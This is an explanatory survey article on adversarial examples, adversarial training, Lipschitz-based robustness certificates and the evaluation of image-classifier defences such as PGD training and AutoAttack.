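# Adversarial training and Lipschitz regularisation: how they work, what they cost and what they guarantee

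## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and Lipschitz constants

Adversarial training and Lipschitz regularisation are two families of methods for keeping a machine-learning model's answer the same when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. Such a network passes the brightness values of an image's pixels through a chain of layers and outputs a score for each class, such as cat or truck. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are, is small on a set of labelled examples. High accuracy on ordinary test images is poor evidence of accuracy on images that an opponent has chosen.

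Adversarial training fits the weights to the worst inputs that an attack can find near each training example. Lipschitz regularisation limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes, and for some networks this yields a mathematical proof that a particular prediction is stable. Surviving every attack tried so far is weaker than having such a proof, and much of the literature concerns this difference.

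### The discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Spammers did something similar in the early 2000s, when they padded their messages with innocent words to get past filters. The first systematic attacks targeted linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, the idea that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade then became more widespread.

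*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first released in 2013) undermined that hope with a general method of attack. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the classifier's "malicious" score fastest. If the sample goes beyond a maximum distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. The main test was malware in PDF files, with a detector that counted keywords. Because deleting content can break a PDF, the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear support vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) almost every time. Nonlinear detectors could also be evaded, though less easily. *Wild Patterns*, from the same group, also credits the paper with the first adversarial examples against nonlinear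 learners on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. That seems slightly generous, because the "3" that the paper turns into a "7" fooled a linear machine.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the name "adversarial examples". Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel in its allowed range. They could only approximate the smallest change, but for every network and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. On AlexNet, which had recently set the standard in image recognition, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The paper shows randomly chosen examples, all of which the network classified as "ostrich".

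Random noise is much less harmful than adversarial changes. One of their small digit networks classified every training digit correctly, but adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify all of them. Gaussian noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. So the directions that cause errors are rare, and an attacker has to search for them.

The changes also carried over between models. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data, made adversarial examples for the first, enlarged the changes to 0.1, and fed the results to the second. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with under 3% of images altered by noise of the same size. An attacker may therefore not need the target model. Biggio and colleagues had found much the same with PDFs. An attacker who trained a stand-in detector on 100 files,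 labelled by querying the real one, succeeded only slightly less often than an attacker with full access.

### Threat models, norms and budgets

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker may do, which is specified in a threat model. Biggio and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and capability to alter the data. Most research on image classifiers assumes that the attacker has the trained weights and can compute gradients through them, but can change the image only by adding a perturbation δ whose size is within a perturbation budget ε.

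A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this to the range from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. On small colour images, the usual budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ and 36/255 (about 0.141) in ℓ2. Work that measures robustness with attacks tends to use ℓ∞, and work that proves robustness tends to use ℓ2.

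These two budgets allow quite different attacks. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, about twelve times the usual ℓ2 budget. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can instead change a single value by 36/255, whereas the ℓ∞ budget limits each value to a change of 8/255. A robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm and budget, and figures under different norms are not comparable.

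A norm also only approximates what a real attacker can do. Biggio and colleagues wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning. Norms fit photographs less well, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change it by a large amount in either norm even though it looks the same to a person.

### Lipschitz constants

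The other half of the subject starts from the network. Write F(x) for the list of scores that the network computes on input x. F is Lipschitz, after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, if there is a number L such that for every pair of inputs

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works, which is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition applies to the network's scores and not to the predicted label, which jumps at the boundary between two classes.

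The constant is global if the inequality must hold for all inputs, and local if it need only hold for inputs in some neighbourhood of a given point. The function x² has no global constant because it gets steeper without limit, but its local constant between −1 and 1 is 2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind language models, as locally Lipschitz with no global bound. A local constant is never larger than the global one and is often much smaller, but each input needs its own calculation.

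A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector. Its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is exactly the spectral norm of W, which is the largest singular value of W and the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. Convolutions, the sliding filters in image networks, are also linear maps, so they have spectral norms too. Networks apply nonlinear functions between the linear layers. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has constant 1, so it never increases the distance between two inputs.

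Layers combine by multiplication. If f amplifies changes by at most L₁, and g then amplifies the result by at most L₂, the two together amplify by at most L₁ · L₂:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that a network's constant can therefore grow exponentially with depth. For example, twenty layers that each double a change could together amplify it about a million times.

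Szegedy and colleagues had made this calculation in 2013. Their bounds for AlexNet's eight convolutional and fully connected layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and the product was about 793,000. The true constant may be far lower, because the direction one layer stretches most is seldom the one the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, though small enough bounds rule them out. In the same paper, which gave adversarial examples their name, they outlined what are now the two main lines of defence by suggesting a penalty on each layer's bound during training and by trying to mix adversarial examples into the training data.

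### The margin certificate

A Lipschitz constant becomes a guarantee once it meets the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. Call the predicted class y and let j be any rival. To change the prediction, a perturbation δ has to close the gap between F_y and F_j for some j. The attacker does this most efficiently by pushing F_y down and F_j up by equal amounts. Closing a gap of 2.0 that way moves each score by 1.0, and the list of scores then moves a distance of √(1² + 1²), or √2. In general, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times the ℓ2 distance that the whole list of scores moves. That distance is itself at most L · ‖δ‖₂. Putting the two together gives

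gap after the perturbation ≥ margin − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

The right-hand side stays positive, and the prediction stays the same, as long as

‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L).

This radius is a certificate that covers every perturbation within it, including those that no known attack would find. Once L is known, computing the radius takes one ordinary run of the network.

Suppose the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.0, a margin of 2.0. If L = 1, the radius is 2.0 / 1.414, or 1.41, ten times the usual ℓ2 budget of 36/255. If L = 1,000, the radius is 0.0014, a hundredth of that budget and less than one brightness step on one pixel. With the layer-by-layer bound for AlexNet, the radius would be under two millionths, which is still a valid guarantee but too small to be useful.

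The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides both the margin and L by 1,000, which leaves the radius unchanged. Neither a small Lipschitz constant nor a large margin is therefore enough on its own to show that a model is robust.

The certificate also depends on the norm. Luo and colleagues prove a general version in which √2 becomes 2 for ℓ∞, with L also measured in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 radius can instead be converted to ℓ∞, but the result is much smaller. On an image with 3,072 values, even a large ℓ2 radius of 1.41 guarantees only that the prediction stays the same when every value shifts by up to about 6.5/255, short of the usual 8/255.

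A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network confidently classifies an image of a truck as a cat, the certificate guarantees that it will do the same throughout the neighbourhood of that image, as Brau and colleagues note.

### Measured and certified robustness

The main measure of robustness, for a fixed norm and budget, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly requires determining, for each input, whether any allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so in practice the running time of exact methods can increase sharply as networks grow. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the share instead.

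To get an upper bound on the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still gets right. Most papers call the measured share robust accuracy, although Brau and colleagues reserve the term for the true share. The measured share may be too high because the attack may have missed perturbations that work, and adding another attack can only lower it. For a lower bound, researchers count the inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate covers the whole budget. This is certified robust accuracy, and a better proof for the same model can only raise it.

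Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack breaks 40 of those, leaving a robust accuracy of 50%, and certificates cover 30, for a certified robust accuracy of 30%. The true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%, but it can't be narrowed further because the other 20 images were neither broken by the attack nor certified. These bounds hold only if both numbers come from the same model under the same norm and budget. A score against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 and an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 do not bound the same quantity.

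The upper bound can mislead badly, and it did so from the start. When Biggio and colleagues ran their plain gradient attack on neural networks, the networks looked much more robust than the support vector machines because their score was almost flat over large regions. The attack had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that drew the sample towards known harmless files, the attack could continue and many more samples evaded detection, which exposed a weakness the plain attack had missed.

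Robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even though no available method can prove it, perhaps because the only bound on L that is practical to compute is far too large to be useful. A linear classifier can be certifiable without being robust. The distance from an input to its decision boundary can be calculated exactly, so certificates are tight and easy to compute, but the distances may be tiny. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues, changes averaging 0.062 per pixel made one linear digit classifier fail on every training digit. This was only slightly more than the 0.058 that had defeated the small neural network.

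## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training minimises the average loss that remains after an attacker has changed every training example in the worst way the budget allows. Write θ for all the weights together, and let training image xᵢ have the label yᵢ. With n training examples, the objective is

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

The inner maximisation, in square brackets, searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this min-max problem central to the field and traced its form to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

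Computing the inner maximum exactly would give a guarantee if the resulting loss were small enough. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the largest loss within the budget is below 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no allowed attack can change the answer. But computing the maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it.

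### One training step

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget, one step of adversarial training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and shift every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
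4. Project: return any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed range, and keep it between black and white.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Update the weights with one ordinary gradient step on the loss at the perturbed images.

Step 3 ignores the size of the gradient because an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attack changes all of them, even those that have little effect on the loss.

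Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and K = 10, which are common settings. With these, the attack may move a pixel value of 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive, the first two steps take it to 105 and 107. The third would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. The rest of the image has changed too, and this can flip the sign of the gradient. The fourth step would then take the value down to 106. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20 levels, more than the 16 between 92 and 108, so the value can reach either limit from any starting point.

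The attack starts from scratch each time an image is used in training, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer be the worst. The repeated gradient calculations mean that adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

### From one gradient step to many

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, but their search was too slow for extensive use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

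δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by considering linear models. If a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε · m · n. Each shift may be tiny, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs. For a linear classifier, this single step is the worst perturbation that changes each input by at most ε. One such classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, got 99% wrong after an FGSM change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same step to work on them.

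"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trained networks on a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and FGSM examples. On MNIST, the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so the benefit came from choosing the perturbations adversarially. The paper also enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on adversarial validation examples to decide when to stop training. Both choices anticipated later findings.

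The 17.9% figure was measured with the same one-step attack, FGSM, that had generated the training examples. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) pointed out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues had by then refined it by taking several smaller steps and clipping the result to the perturbation budget after each one. Adding a random start gives PGD, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used.

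### Mądry's experiment on CIFAR-10

Before training anything against PGD, Mądry and colleagues tested how well it finds high-loss inputs by running it on each of a few test images from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended about as far apart as one would expect of random points in the allowed box, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, and that a network trained against PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They conceded that their runs might have missed isolated maxima with higher loss.

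They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. The "wide" network had the same design as the "simple" one, but most of its layers were ten times as wide. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images.

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
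| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. FGSM training at this perturbation budget gave no robustness to PGD, which reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. These networks were also more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, which is a warning sign. They had learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that one gradient step produces.

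The 45.8% is also an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. The same network scored 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training, and its score fell to 45.8% when the attack ran for 20 steps. Researchers have since re-tested models of this kind with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks.

Mądry and colleagues also concluded that robustness requires larger networks than ordinary accuracy does. A boundary that separates a set of points may be simple, but one that must also go around a box centred on each point is more complicated. Their smallest MNIST networks could learn the digits from clean images, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. The CIFAR-10 evidence is more mixed. With PGD training, the wide network had almost eight points more clean accuracy than the simple one, but only two points more robust accuracy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial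 Distillation* (2026) supports the general claim, reporting that robust accuracy depends much more on a network's size and design than standard accuracy does.

The method did far better on MNIST, reaching 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. The trained network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of them rescaled the image and cut off values below a threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels. This works for digits because almost every pixel is close to black or white. Photographs lack this property, which probably explains part of the gap between the two datasets. Thresholds alone are not enough even on MNIST. When the researchers built them into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD attacks succeeded on every test image.

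### Why the gradient is usable

The weight update in step 6 relies on an assumption. The aim is to lower the largest loss in the box, and the perturbation that attains it can shift whenever the weights change. The update nevertheless treats the perturbed image as fixed data. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Suppose that exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, and that the gradient of the loss varies continuously. Then

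gradient of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ] = gradient of loss(θ, x + δ*, y),

where both gradients are with respect to θ and the right-hand side holds δ* fixed.

As a toy example, let θ be a single weight, let the attacker choose δ between −1 and 1, and let the loss be θ · δ. At θ = 2, the attacker maximises the loss by choosing δ = 1. With δ fixed at 1, the loss is θ, which has slope 1. The largest loss over all δ is |θ|, which also has slope 1 at θ = 2, so a small step that lowers the loss at δ = 1 also lowers the largest loss.

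At θ = 0 the argument fails. Every δ gives a loss of zero there, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the slope is again 1 and the update lowers θ, for example to −0.1. The attack then returns δ = −1, and the largest loss has risen from 0 to 0.1. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted a corollary in Mądry's paper that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction that lowers the largest loss. The corollary's proof shows that the largest loss rises along the gradient and wrongly infers that it must fall in the opposite direction. At θ = 0 the largest loss is at the bottom of a V, so it rises in both directions. Cevher, a co-author of the 2023 paper, later used this function to explain the result in a seminar talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*.

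With two weights, the same failure can occur away from any minimum, unlike in the toy problem, where θ = 0 is already the best weight. Suppose two perturbations tie for the largest loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A small step against the first gradient lowers the first loss but raises the second, whereas a small step in the direction (0, −1) lowers both.

Exact ties for the highest loss may be rare, but near-ties between perturbations seem to be the norm. Cevher found, as did Mądry and colleagues, that attacks from different random starts end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that an update that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example can therefore make it more vulnerable to others for the same input.

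Two more of the theorem's assumptions fail in deep networks. ReLU layers have kinks, so the gradient is not continuous everywhere. Mądry and colleagues reply that training practically never lands exactly on a kink, which seems fair. PGD also finds local peaks, while the theorem requires the highest one. They respond that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where the peak found is the highest. This guarantees progress against the example found, which is much weaker than progress against the whole box. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply and justifies the method by its results, at least for the kind of perturbation used in training.

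Latorre and colleagues proposed a replacement that collects several perturbations for each input and looks for the weight update that best lowers the largest loss among them. On CIFAR-10, training was more stable and robustness rose faster early on. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs and is common in image models. The researchers say current theory can't explain why.

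### What the search misses

Even with a perfect weight update, there would still be the problem of the search. Whatever perturbation the attack finds,

loss at the perturbation found ≤ largest loss within the budget.

Training lowers the left-hand side of the inequality, which, as Brau and colleagues point out, is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A guarantee would need an upper bound. If the attack finds a loss of 0.2, the true maximum might be 0.21 or 5. The FGSM-trained networks in the table are an extreme case, with 95% accuracy on examples found by the training attack and 0% on those found by a better search. PGD is a much better search than FGSM, but the loss it finds is still only a lower bound.

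Training can also widen the gap. It can lower the left-hand side by removing adversarial examples or by reshaping the loss so that the attack no longer finds them, which is called gradient masking. The training loss can be equally low in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a different attack or a proof.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) raises a separate objection. Even if the search were perfect, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy might not cause a mistake. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two outcomes. In the first, the correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one rival gets 0.09 and the other eight get 0.10 each, so the prediction is still correct even though the loss is 2.2. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a single rival gets 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, with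 a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first outcome and misses the adversarial example.

Their remedy gives the attacker and the network different objectives. For each rival class, the attacker maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference across classes. The network can be fooled within the perturbation budget if the true maximum is positive, but not if it is negative. The network's weights are still trained to minimise cross-entropy on the perturbed input. This corrects the attacker's objective, but the new attack also uses gradient steps and can miss the maximum. The trained networks were about as robust as those from standard methods, which suggests that the mismatch does less harm in practice than one might expect from the example.

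### Robust overfitting

Robustness on new images can fall even as robustness on the training images improves. Rice and colleagues found this when they repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked test performance throughout training. Robust test accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on perturbed training images had kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. It surprised people because image networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least don't get worse, however long they are trained.

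The effect appeared on every dataset tested. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, continuing to train a published model cut its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5% at a budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget, robust accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. Larger networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, but their robustness still dropped between the two. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly didn't prevent the drop, and the peaks were lower.

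The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Choosing the stopping point on the test images would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images for this purpose. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the point that scored best on the test images. With the same architecture and attack as TRADES, a penalty-based method then regarded as a substantial advance, plain PGD training stopped at its best point reached 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all the recent improvements on PGD training.

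When training ran to the end, none of the usual methods for reducing overfitting did better than early stopping. On the smaller network, training with an ℓ2 penalty on the weights finished at 44.8% accuracy. Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, finished at 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, at 50.9%. Only more data gave a clear improvement. Adding 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled gave 59.8% at the best point, but accuracy varied so much from epoch to epoch that early stopping was still necessary.

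Later work has narrowed down when the problem occurs, but not settled why. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared four budgets on CIFAR-10 and found the decline much less pronounced at 2/255 than at larger ones. Proposed causes include noisy labels, memorisation of training examples that the network cannot classify robustly, and settling on weights where a small change raises the loss sharply. The last of these motivates adversarial weight perturbation, which also shifts the weights in a harmful direction during training to favour solutions that tolerate such shifts. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists this method and softened labels among the remedies, and distinguishes the gradual decline from the sudden collapse that can occur in one-step training.

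Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the cross-entropy attack, because the overfitting did not appear when they trained on CIFAR-10 with their own objective. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that presents the same method, dismisses most other remedies as heuristics that don't fix the underlying flaw. Results on one dataset are weak evidence for such a general diagnosis. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode, which early stopping and averaging the weights during training only partly relieve.

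Part of the difficulty may lie in the task itself. According to work reviewed in *Does Order Matter* (2026), robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in very simple models. This fits with the benefit Rice and colleagues got from extra images. However, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that large networks can fit the perturbed training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, provided that the data are good enough, the classes are well separated and the perturbations are suitably limited. Some gap between training and test robustness is still unavoidable. The proof constructs such networks directly, so it does not show whether gradient training would find them.

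## How robustness is tested and what adversarially trained image models score

A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Re-tests with better attacks have cut many published scores, some to zero. Scores for adversarially trained models have fallen less than those for most other defences.

### Gradient masking

A defence that masks gradients leaves the adversarial examples in place but makes the gradient that PGD follows to find them unreliable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways a defence's design can cause this.

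Some defences contain an operation with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each brightness value into ten bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.69 changes none of the bits, so the gradient is zero, but a slightly larger increase flips a whole bit at once. Other defences act at random, such as by resizing and padding the image differently each time, and a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Others run a long calculation before classifying, such as a loop that adjusts the image until it looks more natural. The gradient then shrinks towards zero or grows very large as it passes back through the loop.

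An attacker can defeat all of these. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards unchanged but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a ramp instead of a staircase, a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but following it for enough steps still produces adversarial examples. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Against defences that involve long calculations, they used BPDA again or rewrote the search in variables that give usable gradients.

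Masking also leaves traces, because some comparisons have a known answer when an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than one with full access, who could have used the same method.
- The attack sometimes fails even with an unlimited budget, which would let it replace the image with a picture of something else.
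- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

These signs have exposed real cases of gradient masking, though a defence can mask gradients without showing any of them. In its designers' tests, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a direct attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network, which is the second sign on the list. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

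Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without proof, that their defences were robust against an attacker with full access. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks completely defeated six of those within the original papers' budgets. Accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to 0% for a classifier that randomly resized its images, and from 46% to 9% for one that first cleaned each image with a generative model. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. It replaces each image with a close match from a generative model. Some of the images that model can produce are themselves adversarial, so the defence would fail if it matched images perfectly, but its imprecise matching happens to spoil many attacks.

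The two defences whose claims held up under attack were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, in line with the original claim. Adversarial training changes the weights but adds nothing to the network that would block or randomise the gradient, and Mądry and colleagues had already checked for all five warning signs. The attacks also succeeded on many images, as expected when gradients are usable. The other defence was a variant that takes some of its training examples from an earlier network. Its claims held up because its designers had tested it properly and claimed little. At half the budget, it kept only 15% accuracy, while Mądry's method kept over 70%.

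### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues fitted their attacks to each defence by hand. Most researchers test their own defences with PGD, for which they must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss. A poor choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes those choices by running four attacks with the same settings on every model. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

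One of the four attacks is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. The initial step size equals the full width of the allowed range, so the search starts by covering the whole range. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. PGD with a fixed step size tends to stop improving after a few steps, so running it for a thousand steps is not evidence of a strong attack.

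Cross-entropy has its own weakness, which is very confident networks. If the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Multiplying every score by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single prediction. AutoAttack therefore also runs APGD on a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

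DLR = −(score of correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, with the correct class on top, the loss is −2.0/2.5, or −0.8. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.8. The loss becomes positive once the prediction is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version to try to push the image into each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

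Of the other two attacks, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. It uses gradients of the scores instead of the loss, which helps on some networks that mask their gradients. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can work even where they are useless. It tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that help.

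The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at a budget of about 8/255. Level-set training tries to control the shape of the decision boundary. Jacobian regularisation penalises the network's input gradients. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

| Defence | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
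|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Level-set training | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On Mądry's network the three gradient attacks give nearly the same accuracy, as one would expect when the gradients are useful to an attack. On each of the other networks, at least one attack is much weaker than the best. The DLR attack was the most dependable across all the networks Croce and Hein tested, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while cross-entropy APGD was once 89 points behind. Accuracy is lower under the combined attacks than under any single one because different attacks succeed on different images.

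The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy over 43 networks was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that contain no randomness, and it gave a lower score than the original paper for all but one. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Thirteen networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. Most variants of adversarial training lost only a few points, but some defences that had been reported as better than Mądry's were worse. The score of one from 2019 fell from 68.7% to 36.5%. In a separate test, AutoAttack also lowered the scores of all six randomised networks, averaging its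 gradients over 20 random draws for three of them.

### When a defence needs its own attack

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its settings are fixed and public, so a defence can pass it, on purpose or by accident, without being robust. That is why Athalye and colleagues ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

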